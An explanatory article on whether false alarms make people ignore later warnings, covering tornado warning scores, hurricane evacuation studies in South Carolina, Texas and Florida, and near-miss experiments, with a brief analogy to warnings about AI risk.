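# Do False Alarms Make People Ignore Later Warnings? Hurricanes, Tornadoes and AI Risk

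## What counts as a false alarm and what the cry-wolf claim says

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises false alarms about a wolf, so the villagers ignore him when one comes. Weather forecasters and emergency managers have worried about the effect for decades, because they warn often and most of the people they warn come to no harm. Before Hurricane Sandy struck the northeastern United States in 2012, a resident in its path told a reporter, "I'm afraid people will tune out because of all the false alarms before". Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, quotes this remark. It also reports that the National Weather Service, the US agency that issues weather warnings, asked anyone who thought the storm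 was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

Hurricanes and tornadoes are good cases for testing the claim because they recur and there are records of who received a warning and what followed. People who warn about the risks of artificial intelligence have a similar worry. If they call a system dangerous and little goes wrong, fewer people may listen to their next warning. The records for testing this are much more limited.

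### Counting warnings and events

Meteorologists use a contingency table to set out the four possible outcomes, based on whether a forecaster warns and whether a tornado occurs in the stated place and time. The table below shows an invented season with 100 warnings and 40 tornadoes, assuming one tornado for each correct warning.

| | Tornado occurs | No tornado occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit: 25 | False alarm: 75 |
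| No warning | Missed event: 15 | True negative: no count |

The false-alarm ratio (FAR) divides false alarms by all warnings:

FAR = 75 / (25 + 75) = 0.75

The probability of detection (POD) divides warned events by all events:

POD = 25 / (25 + 15) = 0.625

The two scores are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. Forecasters caught well over half of the tornadoes in this season, so a FAR of 0.75 does not mean that they miss three tornadoes in four. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* uses the same table to score Canadian warnings.

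FAR and POD tend to rise and fall together because both depend on the warning threshold, the forecast probability above which a forecaster issues a warning. In *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues matched 1,722 US tornado warnings from 2018 with an algorithm's estimates of the chance of a tornado, based on radar data. They then calculated what would have happened if forecasters had warned only above a fixed probability. A threshold of 30% would have caught about 80% of the tornadoes in that set, with a FAR of about 0.6. A threshold of 40% would have caught only about 60% and lowered the FAR only slightly. Forecasters accept many false alarms partly because missing a tornado can do much more harm than making people take shelter unnecessarily.

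The false-alarm *rate* is a different measure from the false-alarm ratio (FAR). It divides false alarms by all the occasions on which no tornado occurred, so it needs a number for the empty cell of the table, which covers occasions with no warning and no tornado. That number is arbitrary because there is no natural way to count the times a tornado didn't happen. If forecasters looked at 1,000 storms in the invented season, 885 were true negatives and the false-alarm rate is 75 / (75 + 885), or about 0.08. If they looked at 10,000 storms, the rate drops below 0.01. The FAR is 0.75 in both cases. A "false-alarm rate" of 75% in an article about tornadoes is almost certainly the ratio. The ratio is also the relevant measure for the cry-wolf claim, which concerns people who have received warnings.

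### The national scores

The invented season is close to the real ones. *From Vision to Value* (Graham, 2026), a presentation by the National Weather Service's director, gives the number of tornado warnings in 2025 as 3,014. *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from NOAA, the service's parent agency, puts the usual number at about 2,900 a year.

*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commerce Department's inspector general, compares the scores with the agency's own targets, currently a FAR of at most 71% and a POD of at least 72%. The service met its FAR target in 9 of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022, but it has not met its POD target since fiscal 2011, after which forecasters began to hold back more warnings. Yearly POD values in NOAA's dataset, which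 the department updated in March 2024, include 57%, 58%, 61%, 63% and 64%. The recent national FAR is therefore roughly 70%, and the POD is roughly 60%. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey study of the southeastern states, gives a slightly higher average share of false alarms, 75%. At either rate, the service issues more than 2,000 false tornado alarms a year.

Figures for short periods can differ greatly from these averages. The National Weather Service's June 2024 email *Severe Weather Stats for 2024 (thus far)* (2024) gave "highly preliminary" figures for the first ten days of that month: 90 warnings, a FAR of 0.80 and a POD of 0.532. That is too few warnings to show a change in the service's skill, but a family who received some of them might well have drawn a conclusion about how reliable the warnings were.

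The official POD is also finer-grained than the simple fraction above. Since October 2007 the service has divided each tornado's track into one-minute segments and calculated the share that fell inside a warned area while the warning was in force. The national POD is the average of those shares. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes and was warned 7 minutes after touchdown. The simple fraction requires someone to classify that tornado as a hit or a miss, whereas the official method counts it as slightly more than half detected, provided the warning covered the rest of the track.

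Some recorded false alarms in sparsely populated areas were probably tornadoes that nobody saw. A tornado warning counts as verified only if somebody sees the tornado or finds its damage afterwards. Holiday and colleagues note that weak tornadoes in rural areas often escape detection, and in their 2018 data, warnings for the most densely populated third of areas were verified more often than the rest.

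### What a household sees

A household's experience of false alarms differs from the national FAR, because the service scores a warning as correct if a tornado occurs anywhere inside the warned area. For example, a tornado might cut a path 10 kilometres long and 200 metres wide through a warned area of 1,000 square kilometres (round figures, for illustration). The path covers 2 square kilometres, or 0.2% of the area. The warning counts as a hit, even though 99.8% of the warned land has no tornado damage.

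With a FAR of 0.75, 25 of every 100 warnings that cover a given house verify, and each of those has a 0.2% chance of a direct strike on that house. The family can expect a direct strike once in about 2,000 warnings. If they count a warning as correct only when their own house is hit, practically every warning they receive is false, and halving the official FAR would hardly change that.

Most people judge a warning by more than whether the tornado hit their own home. Many would call it justified if they saw wrecked barns on the local news, or hail and a green sky from the porch. In surveys, people disagree widely about what counts as a false alarm. So the perceived false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that a person believes to be false, can be higher or lower than the recorded one. Even when a tornado does arrive, it may do little damage that people notice. Bewley and colleagues count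 about 1,400 US tornadoes a year between fiscal 2008 and 2022, of which about 1,170 were in the two weakest classes and did light to moderate damage.

Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) criticised the two-by-two table in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, arguing that outcomes lie on a continuum from a clear hit through a close call to a wholly unjustified alarm. The table counts a warning as a false alarm whether it was followed by a funnel cloud that never quite reached the ground or by an ordinary rain shower. If a tornado touches down one kilometre outside the warned area, the table counts the warning as a false alarm and the tornado as a missed event, though people living nearby would say the warning was nearly right.

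This seems correct as a description of how people judge warnings, and it matters for the cry-wolf claim. If close calls sustain belief in warnings while unjustified alarms weaken it, two counties with the same FAR could have very different levels of trust. In practice, though, someone must decide how close a close call has to be. The yes-or-no table is still used largely because two clerks working from the same records will fill it in the same way.

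"Near miss" has two meanings. Mackie uses it only for events that came *without* a warning and could have caused harm but did not. Hurricane researchers use it more widely, for any event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not, with or without a warning. The wider meaning better suits storms that turn away from a coast at the last moment.

Warnings that give probabilities are also harder to call false. A deterministic warning is a forecast that a tornado is coming, so it is false if none comes. A probabilistic warning gives, say, a 30% chance, which the absence of a tornado does not refute. Only a long run of 30% warnings can show whether the number was right. Mackie compares this to fire insurance, which was not a mistake just because the house didn't burn, though people who have boarded up their windows may not see it that way.

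### From false alarms to casualties

The full cry-wolf claim is that when more false alarms are recorded, people perceive more of them, trust warnings less, take protective action less often, and so suffer more casualties. It is best to treat these as separate steps, because the evidence on each is different.

The cry-wolf claim first requires people to notice how many warnings are false, since they can hardly lose trust because of false alarms they haven't noticed. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* found no correlation between the false-alarm ratios that residents perceived and those their counties had recorded.

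People may also notice a false alarm and forgive it. According to Mackie, people are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning if they understand why a false alarm happened, and their response also depends on whether they have been through one false alarm or a series of them. A storm that weakened an hour before landfall, for example, is easier to excuse than a siren nobody can explain.

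How much people trust warnings doesn't always predict whether they take protective action. A man who thinks forecasters exaggerate may still go down to the basement because his children are frightened or because it takes only ten minutes, while a woman who fully believes the warning may stay put because she has no basement and no car.

Casualties depend heavily on luck, the strength of the storm and the strength of the building, as well as on whether people take protective action. In its reply to the inspector general, which Bewley and colleagues reprint, NOAA said that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and that half of the deadly ones kill one person. A few terrible days therefore dominate the death toll, and the noise in the numbers makes a cry-wolf effect hard to detect. A study that does find a correlation between false alarms and casualties still has to show that false alarms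 affect casualties by changing people's trust and behaviour. The correlation could instead come from something else about the places with many false alarms, such as how people there build their houses.

The official scores measure only the warnings themselves. Bewley and colleagues found that the National Weather Service has no data on how the public responds to its messages. Although the agency knows its FAR to the percentage point, it cannot tell from its own records whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

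The psychological account of the middle of the chain comes from *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), by the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In his laboratory experiments, volunteers waited for an electric shock that the experimenter then called off. Breznitz measured their fear through bodily signs such as heart rate and through their own reports, and found that it was weaker when the experimenter repeated the threat. He called this the false-alarm effect and thought it happened because the cancelled threat made the next one less credible. Drawing on Breznitz, Mackie adds that people who responded to a false alarm can feel that they lost face and were foolish to believe it. That gives them a reason to hold back next time even if their view of the forecaster has not changed.

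The experiments are good evidence that people fear a threat less after an earlier one was cancelled, but weaker evidence about how people respond to storm warnings. Breznitz measured fear, and a person who feels little fear can still go to the basement out of habit. His volunteers also had little information beyond what the experimenter told them, whereas people under a tornado warning can look out of the window, turn on the television or ring a neighbour.

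### Tornado warnings and evacuation orders

How much lost trust matters depends on what people have to do when warned, which is very different for tornadoes and hurricanes. The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) explains that local forecast offices issue a tornado warning when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one, and that the warning reaches people through sirens, broadcasters and their phones. A tornado *watch*, which typically lasts six to eight hours, means only that conditions favour tornadoes. The National Weather Service aims to give warnings an average lead time of 13 minutes. People who receive a warning only have to go to the lowest floor, stay away from windows and wait.

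State or local officials order hurricane evacuations, often a day or more before the storm arrives, while its track is still uncertain. Obeying can mean hours in traffic, several nights in a motel, lost wages and an unattended house. If the storm turns away, families who left will remember going through all this for nothing.

One would expect the cry-wolf effect to show up more readily in evacuations than in sheltering, because evacuating is a greater burden. As a rough example, suppose a person counts the harm as a loss of 1,000 units, sheltering as a loss of 1 and evacuating as a loss of 50, and that either action gives full protection. Sheltering is worth it when the chance of harm exceeds 0.1%, and evacuating when it exceeds 5%. If false alarms lower the chance this person attaches to a warning from 10% to 4%, they should still shelter from a tornado but will no longer evacuate for a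 hurricane.

Other differences could make the cry-wolf effect stronger for tornadoes than for hurricanes. Places that get tornado warnings get them far more often than coastal areas get hurricane warnings, so people there have more false alarms to learn from. With 13 minutes' notice, they also have little time to check a warning they half believe, while a family on the coast has days to compare forecasts, watch what the neighbours do and change its mind.

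## Evacuations for hurricanes that missed: South Carolina in 1996 and later storms

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, for Hurricane Bertha in July and Hurricane Fran in September. Forecast tracks pointed at the state both times, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. South Carolina had strong winds and some damage but no direct strike. The two orders covered almost the same places, including the barrier islands, all beachfront property and all low-lying areas. People who had left in July were therefore told to leave again about eight weeks later.

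The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter used the two storms to test the cry-wolf claim. Their interviewers reached the coast less than two weeks after Fran, according to *Crying Wolf*, a talk about the study (Dow 1998). They approached residents at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores, and about three-quarters agreed to an interview of five to ten minutes. The South Carolina sample was 128 people in Hilton Head, in the south of the state, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, in the north.

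Of these residents, 42% evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. About 76% made the same decision both times.

The cry-wolf claim is mainly about people who left for Bertha, came home to a house still standing, and then stayed for Fran. Dow didn't report how many people did this, but we can estimate it from her percentages. If 24% changed their decision and the share leaving rose by 18 points, only about 3% left for Bertha and stayed for Fran, while about 21% did the reverse.

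| | Left for Fran | Stayed for Fran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 39% | 3% | 42% |
| Stayed for Bertha | 21% | 37% | 58% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

On these figures, more than nine in ten people who evacuated for Bertha evacuated again for Fran. The table is approximate because the percentages may not all describe exactly the same people. The interviewers accepted anyone who had been in the area for at least one of the storms.

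### The reasons people gave

People who left usually gave several reasons. The governor's order and media reports mattered about equally, followed by household matters such as children, pets, holiday plans, work and possible flooding. People who stayed mostly thought that a direct hit was unlikely or would not be severe, or that their house was safe enough. About 7% stayed because they were expected at work.

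Dow and Cutter also asked which sources of information people found most reliable for each storm. They reasoned that if crying wolf were a major problem, perceived reliability would drop after Bertha. Instead, the share who named the media as their most reliable source went up.

This is a weak test, because the media hadn't ordered anyone to leave. Someone who lost faith in the governor in July and watched the Weather Channel in September would also raise the media's score. The Weather Channel was the most trusted single source, named by 15–18% of people, against 6–8% for the governor's office. Notes published with the talk describe a "significant reduction in the credibility of governmental officials", but the interviewers took no measurements before Bertha, so they couldn't observe such a fall directly. If it did happen, trust in officials can drop while most people keep evacuating.

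When interviewers asked about the next hurricane, about a third of people said they would leave, 48% said it would depend and 21% said they would stay. Only a few of those who would stay blamed the false alarms. One said, "Government leaders cried wolf too often." The largest group thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who would stay, 81% had not left for Bertha or Fran, so the trouble of evacuating for either storm can't be what discouraged them.

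Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor part. She was more worried about residents who seemed unwilling to leave in any circumstances. She put them at about 30%, although only 21% had said outright that they wouldn't leave. People who said their decision would depend wanted to know the storm's strength, its path and the chance of a direct hit or a flood. Fewer than 2% of them mentioned an order from the governor or local officials.

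### What two storms in one season can show

The study is good evidence that one false alarm doesn't make most people ignore the next order. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because Fran was stronger than Bertha. Suppose 70% of residents would have left for Fran if Bertha had never happened. The July false alarm would then have lowered evacuation by ten percentage points, but the survey would still have shown a rise from 42% to 60%. To detect such a drop, Dow and Cutter would have needed a similar stretch of coast that was ordered out for Fran but not for Bertha, and the governor ordered out the whole coast both times.

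The false alarm's effect could be larger than the 3% who left for Bertha and stayed for Fran. Some of the 37% who stayed both times might have left for Fran if Bertha had not confirmed their view that there was no need. Fran also came after only one recent false alarm, whereas emergency managers mostly worry about a long run of them.

The interviews also showed that some residents stayed because of traffic, even though they may have fully believed the warning. Only one route leads off Hilton Head, and confusion during the Bertha evacuation caused a large traffic jam. These residents decided to wait for it to clear, but by then the forecast track had shifted north, so they never left.

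### The evidence from many storms

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), a meta-analysis, is the broadest test since then. It averages the results of 38 studies of responses to real hurricanes and 11 in which people said what they would do in an imagined one. People were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw the weather worsening or other people leaving, or expected to suffer severely themselves.

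Mensour (2024) summarized the article for the charity Evidence Aid in *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane*. Mensour writes that having evacuated unnecessarily before did not influence people's later decisions, and that this should allay concerns about false alarms.

That is probably too reassuring. An earlier version of the analysis appears in Shih-Kai Huang's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*. Huang found only five studies that had measured unnecessary evacuation, with about 2,000 respondents between them, and his own rule was that an average needed at least six studies to mean much. The average correlation between past unnecessary evacuation and leaving was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.04. The published article drew on more studies, so its figures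 may differ.

If half of all households had evacuated unnecessarily before and half left for the next storm, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that 47% of households with that experience left, against 53% of the others. At the lower end of the interval, the gap would be 15 points, which would matter a great deal to an emergency manager. At the upper end, households with the experience would be slightly more likely to leave. An official warning had an average correlation of 0.36 in the same analysis, or a gap of 36 points on the same assumptions.

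The results of the five studies also varied by more than chance would explain. Four found a negative relationship, and the fifth found no statistically significant one. False alarms probably make people less likely to respond to later warnings in some places and after some storms but not others, in which case the average is not a good guide to any particular coast.

Another problem probably makes the cry-wolf effect look smaller than it is. People who have evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate in the first place, and they tend to live where hurricanes threaten often. Both facts make them more likely to leave next time, regardless of how the false alarm affected them. In Huang's own survey of households after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, people with more experience of unnecessary evacuation were slightly more likely to have left, but this result could hide a real cry-wolf effect.

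Studies of hurricane experience in general have the same problem. Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*, note that earlier work found positive, negative and no effects of experience on evacuation, possibly because researchers measured experience in so many different ways. "Experience" may mean having a house flooded or evacuating unnecessarily.

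### Houston and the evacuation for Rita

Hurricane Rita threatened Texas in September 2005, less than four weeks after Katrina flooded New Orleans. For *An in-person survey investigating public perceptions of and responses to Hurricane Rita*, researchers interviewed 120 residents of the Texas coast. The vast majority had evacuated, and more than half said that Katrina had affected their decision.

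Forecasters first expected Rita to come ashore near Galveston, the island city southeast of Houston. Houston's mayor told everyone who had ever been flooded to leave, which included a great many people because the county is so flat. Huang's survey found that 93% of respondents on the barrier island left, as did 36% of those who lived inland, outside the official risk areas. Rita instead drifted east and came ashore near Sabine Pass, on the Louisiana border.

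Inland evacuees got in the way of coastal ones. *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the survey and found that, on average, coastal Texans left 46 hours before landfall and inland Texans left 34 hours before. People on the coast therefore had less than 12 hours to drive out ahead of the inland traffic.

Many evacuees got stuck in huge traffic jams, and some died. In the worst accident, a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire near Dallas, killing 23 people. The Risky Thinking blog post *Waiting for Hurricanes Ike, Josephine, Kyle, Laura* (2008) claims that the evacuation killed ten times as many people as the storm, but it gives no source, so the ratio is best treated as rough. Still, Houston residents had learned that evacuating could itself be deadly.

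### Disbelief and the cost of leaving

A Houston family might refuse to leave for the next hurricane because they no longer believe the forecast, or they might believe it but stay because they remember how bad the roads were during the last evacuation. The two look the same from the outside, and people often blame both on crying wolf.

The person in the earlier example stayed home because false alarms had lowered their estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to 4%, below the 5% that made evacuating worthwhile. They would also stay home if they still believed the chance was 10% but a day stuck in traffic had taught them that evacuating was three times as much trouble as they had thought. Evacuating would then be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was above 15%.

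Disbelief in warnings and fear of the road need different remedies. Forecasters can reduce disbelief by issuing fewer false alarms or by explaining them better. Neither would help people who are afraid of the road, who need earlier orders, less traffic from inland, or somewhere closer to go. A miserable evacuation could put people off leaving again just as much if the storm did strike, although they would at least feel that it had been worth it.

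Part of the burden of evacuating is financial. A student paper from the Fels Institute of Government (2023) cites an average direct cost of $500 per evacuation for Hurricane Bonnie in 1998 (about $1,000 at today's prices) and reports finding no comparable peer-reviewed study since. After Hurricane Matthew in 2016, DeFlitch argued in *Why we should not demonize residents who refuse to evacuate during hurricanes* that people often stay because leaving is disruptive and hard, and that officials mistake this for complacency.

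Huang's survey of roughly 1,300 households in Louisiana and Texas included separate questions about how bad they had expected the storm to be and what obstacles they had expected if they left, so the two reasons can be compared. The unnecessary evacuations came before the 2005 storms, so the answers don't reflect Rita's traffic jams.

People who had evacuated unnecessarily expected somewhat less of a threat from the storm, which is consistent with disbelief, but they also expected considerably more obstacles. The standardised coefficients, which allow comparison across scales, were 0.26 for expected obstacles and −0.11 for expected threat. The coefficient was −0.05 for expected wind damage, the perception that did most to make people leave.

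Multiplying Huang's coefficients along each path gives a rough estimate of its effect. For a household one standard deviation above average in unnecessary evacuations, lower expectations of the storm cut the odds of leaving by about 6%, and higher expectations of obstacles cut them by about 13%. Together they would lower the share leaving from 83%, the survey average, to about 80%. Both effects seem small, though remembering how hard it was to leave seems to have mattered about twice as much as disbelief.

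This calculation shouldn't carry too much weight, because people answered the questionnaire months after the storms, when those who had stayed might well have exaggerated the traffic to justify staying. Also, expecting obstacles had almost no correlation with leaving on its own, and its effect appears only after adjusting for the model's other variables. Huang called the results ambiguous, but they still suggest that unnecessary evacuations change people's view of evacuating more than their view of hurricanes.

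### Who stayed for Ike, and why

Hurricane Ike struck Galveston in September 2008 and was the first serious test of what people had learned from Rita. Comparing how many people left Houston for each storm would be misleading. According to Risky Thinking, officials advised Houston residents not to evacuate for Ike, to avoid another Rita, so those who stayed home were following instructions. The cry-wolf claim concerns people who were ordered to leave, mainly on and near the coast, and didn't.

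Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* described residents who remembered unnecessary evacuations and had come to see officials as the boy who cried wolf. It also described people who had nowhere to go, had no way to leave, or didn't think the risk was high.

The most useful interviews come from Galveston. In *Should i Stay or Should i Go?* (2016), researchers matched each person who had left with someone from the same neighbourhood who had stayed, so that both had similar means and storm damage. Those who stayed thought the storm was less of a threat than getting caught in traffic. They also thought their houses were sturdy, had been through hurricanes before and wanted to protect their property. Some had run out of time. Those who left had been alarmed by the rising water and had vulnerable relatives to look after.

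The remark that Ike was less of a threat than a traffic jam fits very well with memories of how hard it was to evacuate for Rita, but it doesn't rule out disbelief in the warnings about Ike. A person could say this because they expected terrible traffic, a mild storm, or some of each.

Many people underestimated Ike, but apparently not because of earlier false alarms. In the Galveston interviews, people seem to have based their decision on the storm's wind category, and the flooding was worse than they expected. Similarly, most of the 49 residents interviewed for *Storm Surge and "Certain Death"* about five weeks after landfall had known that Ike might be dangerous, but many were surprised by how much coastal flooding it caused, including some longtime residents. They could have misjudged the flooding even if they fully trusted the wind forecast.

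The best statistical evidence of a cry-wolf effect also comes from Ike. In a household survey published in 2012, which Huang compares with his own, having evacuated unnecessarily before made people less likely to leave for Ike. The effect was direct, meaning that it remained after the model accounted for people's other answers. Huang found no direct effect for Katrina and Rita. He suggests that memories of unnecessary evacuations in 2005 may have made people less willing to leave in 2008, but adds that the mechanism needs more research.

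If that is right, Rita's evacuation made people less likely to leave for a later storm, unlike Bertha's. The reason could be that Bertha's evacuation was mostly an inconvenience, while Rita's was itself a disaster. Expecting obstacles also made people less likely to leave for Ike, which supports this explanation. But a direct effect is whatever the measured perceptions don't explain, so the survey can't show whether people stayed because they doubted the forecast or because they dreaded the drive.

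In the Houston area, the remembered burden of leaving seems at least as important as disbelief in warnings, and probably more so. One explanation is unlikely to fit everyone. In *Heterogeneity Within and Across Households in Hurricane Evacuation Response* (2017), Gladwin, Dixon and colleagues surveyed Houston-area households about Ike and found no clear link between household type and motives until they divided the households into smaller groups.

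Public Health Watch (2026) reports that the nearly $35 billion barrier planned to protect Galveston is still 20 to 30 years from completion. Until then, people will have to leave by road. Brian Murray, a deputy emergency management coordinator for Harris County, which includes Houston, told the outlet that timely evacuation orders and agreement among officials are what matter. Both would make leaving easier, even if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

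### "Hurricane fatigue" in Florida

Florida has had a run of hurricanes since 2022, and people have begun to talk of "hurricane fatigue" or "evacuation fatigue". WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue*, a June 2026 report by an Orlando television station, presents it as a reason some Floridians ignore evacuation orders. The main source is Wendy Rice, a psychologist in Tampa, who describes patients worn out by anxiety and residents who have become "immune to danger". The report gives no figures for how many people left in any storm, so it can't show that fewer people are evacuating than before.

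The term also covers several things. Rice mentions people who came through earlier storms unharmed and now feel invincible. Psychologists have tested this idea in experiments on storms that spared people. She also mentions people who are overwhelmed by the thought of evacuating again, with the packing, the traffic and the uncertainty about what they will come back to. Other people are exhausted by storms that did hit them. Only the first group has learned from being spared, and some of its members may never have evacuated.

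Evacuation records from Tampa Bay would be a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect. In 2022 forecasters expected Hurricane Ian to strike near the bay, but it turned and came ashore well to the south, near Fort Myers. Two years later the same neighbourhoods received evacuation orders for Hurricane Helene and then, two weeks later, for Hurricane Milton. If Ian had produced a cry-wolf effect, people who left for it should have been less likely to leave for Helene than similar people who had stayed, after allowing for the difference in the forecasts. Milton would be a poorer test because Helene had just flooded much of the shore, which would have frightened people into leaving even if they were tired of evacuating.

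Researchers would need to survey the same people more than once, ideally before those people knew how each storm turned out. This can be done at short notice. In an article on PreventionWeb, a research team describes surveying more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall in 2017, and again four to six weeks later. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of whether people left. The team's preliminary analysis also suggested that some people were wrong about whether they were under an evacuation order. In evacuation records alone, someone who stayed because they didn't know about an order would look the same as someone who ignored it, and a reporter could easily attribute their staying to fatigue.

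## Experiments on how near misses change preparation for the next hurricane

When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, forecasters have issued a false alarm and people on the coast have had a near miss. The false alarm may make those people trust forecasters less, while the near miss may make them feel safe regardless of how much they trust forecasters. Interviews after a real storm can't easily separate the two effects. *Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response* (2013) explains that researchers also have few opportunities to study how residents prepare for an approaching hurricane, because hurricanes are so rare.

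Experiments avoid both problems. Participants read about an imaginary hurricane, and the experimenters decide which of them also read about an earlier narrow escape.

### Buying insurance and leaving home

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, ran two studies. In the first, participants who knew of a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Newswise press release about the research, they chose less cover than other participants and in some cases none.

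In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate for a hypothetical hurricane. The researchers varied the stated probability of damage, and people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were still less willing to leave. Dillon and colleagues call the effect strong, but it is a difference between groups responding to an imaginary storm, so an emergency manager can't use it to estimate how many households would stay at home in a real one.

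Both studies included specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as members of the public. The near miss made both groups less cautious, so ignorance about hurricanes or probability can't fully explain the effect.

### "It missed us" and "it nearly hit us"

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using scenarios that included a household facing a hurricane and a Caribbean cruise. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

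Two invented descriptions of the same storm show the difference:

- "A hurricane passed close to your town three years ago. Your house had no damage."
- "A hurricane passed close to your town three years ago. Your house had no damage, but a tree crushed your neighbour's car minutes after she got out."

In both descriptions, the reader comes through unharmed. The first makes it easy to conclude that the house is safe in a hurricane, while the second makes it easy to imagine the tree falling a little earlier or a little to the left. In *Close encounters*, an article about the research, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

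Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups. One read about a near miss with no bad consequences, another read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences, and a third read nothing about earlier storms. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others.

The first group was less cautious than the third, which had read nothing, so we know that a harmless near miss reassures people. Without the third group, the gap between the first two could just mean that hearing about damage frightens people. It is less clear whether a near miss with visible damage makes people more careful than they would have been otherwise, or only takes the reassurance away.

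Some people may also be more inclined than others to find near misses reassuring. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, which its developers tested on 298 people recruited online. Two neighbours could therefore draw opposite lessons from one storm. Dillon says researchers still need to find out which lesson people adopt when they compare their experiences.

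People can often interpret a real storm that misses them either as a sign that they are safe or as a narrow escape. South Carolina residents could see Bertha either way in 1996, when it missed them and struck North Carolina.

### Believing the forecast and still feeling safe

A person who has had a near miss can fully believe a hurricane forecast and still stay at home. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), a study of managers, suggested that a near miss lowers the risk people perceive without necessarily changing their estimate of the statistical probability. Dillon applies the same idea to hurricanes. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and she thinks near misses mainly change people's sense of how bad it would be.

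For example, suppose the person described earlier, who counted the harm from a hurricane as 1,000 units and evacuating as 50, believes the chance of harm is 10%. They expect to lose 100 units by staying, so they leave. If they then come through a storm unharmed, they may begin to picture a hurricane as a noisy night and a few lost roof tiles, which they count as 400 units. They still believe the chance is 10%, but they now expect to lose only 40 units by staying, less than the 50 they would lose by leaving, so they stay.

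| Why the person stays | Chance of harm | Harm | Expected loss from staying | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They doubt the forecast | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 50 |
| They dread the roads | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| They feel safe | 10% | 400 | 40 | 50 |

The last row describes a cry-wolf effect in the broad sense if the storm the person came through was a false alarm, because that false alarm made them less likely to respond to a later warning. But they haven't lost trust in the forecaster, and a better forecasting record wouldn't persuade them to leave.

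The insurance result is especially hard to explain as distrust of forecasters, because people buy flood insurance to cover whatever storms may come and don't need to believe a warning about a particular one.

People can also have near misses when the forecast was right. If a hurricane comes ashore where forecasters said it would but a family's house escapes damage, the family may conclude that hurricanes aren't so bad. Reducing false alarms wouldn't prevent this. Dillon recommends telling people who feel safe more about the harm a storm could do, since facts about its probability and costs may not be enough to make them act.

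In surveys of real evacuations, Huang found that people who had evacuated unnecessarily before Katrina and Rita expected somewhat less of a threat from the next storm. They may have disbelieved the forecast, but they may equally have had the feeling of safety that Dillon describes.

Exactly how near misses reduce preparation is still uncertain. In their 2015 experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which helped explain why they took less protective action. Their willingness to take risks didn't change. Optimism is slightly different from picturing a milder hurricane, because an optimist might accept that one house in ten will be damaged but assume it will be someone else's. That is closer to doubting their own probability of damage.

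### When feeling safer is reasonable

Tinsley and colleagues say that people "illegitimately underestimate the danger" after this sort of near miss. Whether that criticism is fair depends on why those people escaped harm.

Suppose half the houses in a town are sturdy, with a 10% chance of serious damage in a hurricane, and half are weak, with a 50% chance. A family that doesn't know which kind it has should put its chance of damage at 30%. If the house then comes through three hurricanes unharmed, the probability that it is sturdy rises from 50% to about 85%:

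0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

The family's chance of damage in the next hurricane falls to about 16%, so it is right to feel safer. If all three hurricanes had turned away before reaching the town, the family would have learned nothing about how well its house withstands hurricanes, and the chance would still be 30%.

Participants in the evacuation experiment were told the probability of damage, so an earlier lucky escape gave them little reason to feel safer. Coastal residents seldom get a probability for their own house, and some of what they learn from past storms is sensible. But those lessons can mislead them if the next storm is stronger or brings flooding where the last one brought only wind.

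### Six kinds of hurricane experience in Miami

In the experiments, participants read about near misses. Demuth, Morss and colleagues (2016) instead asked people about hurricanes in their own past, in *The Effects of Past Hurricane Experiences on Evacuation Intentions through Risk Perception*. In the winter of 2011–12, they surveyed 255 people living in or beside the highest-risk evacuation zones of Miami-Dade County, Florida. Respondents read about an invented Category 4 hurricane that might affect Miami within 48 hours, then rated how likely they were to evacuate on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.0, and 28% said they would definitely evacuate.

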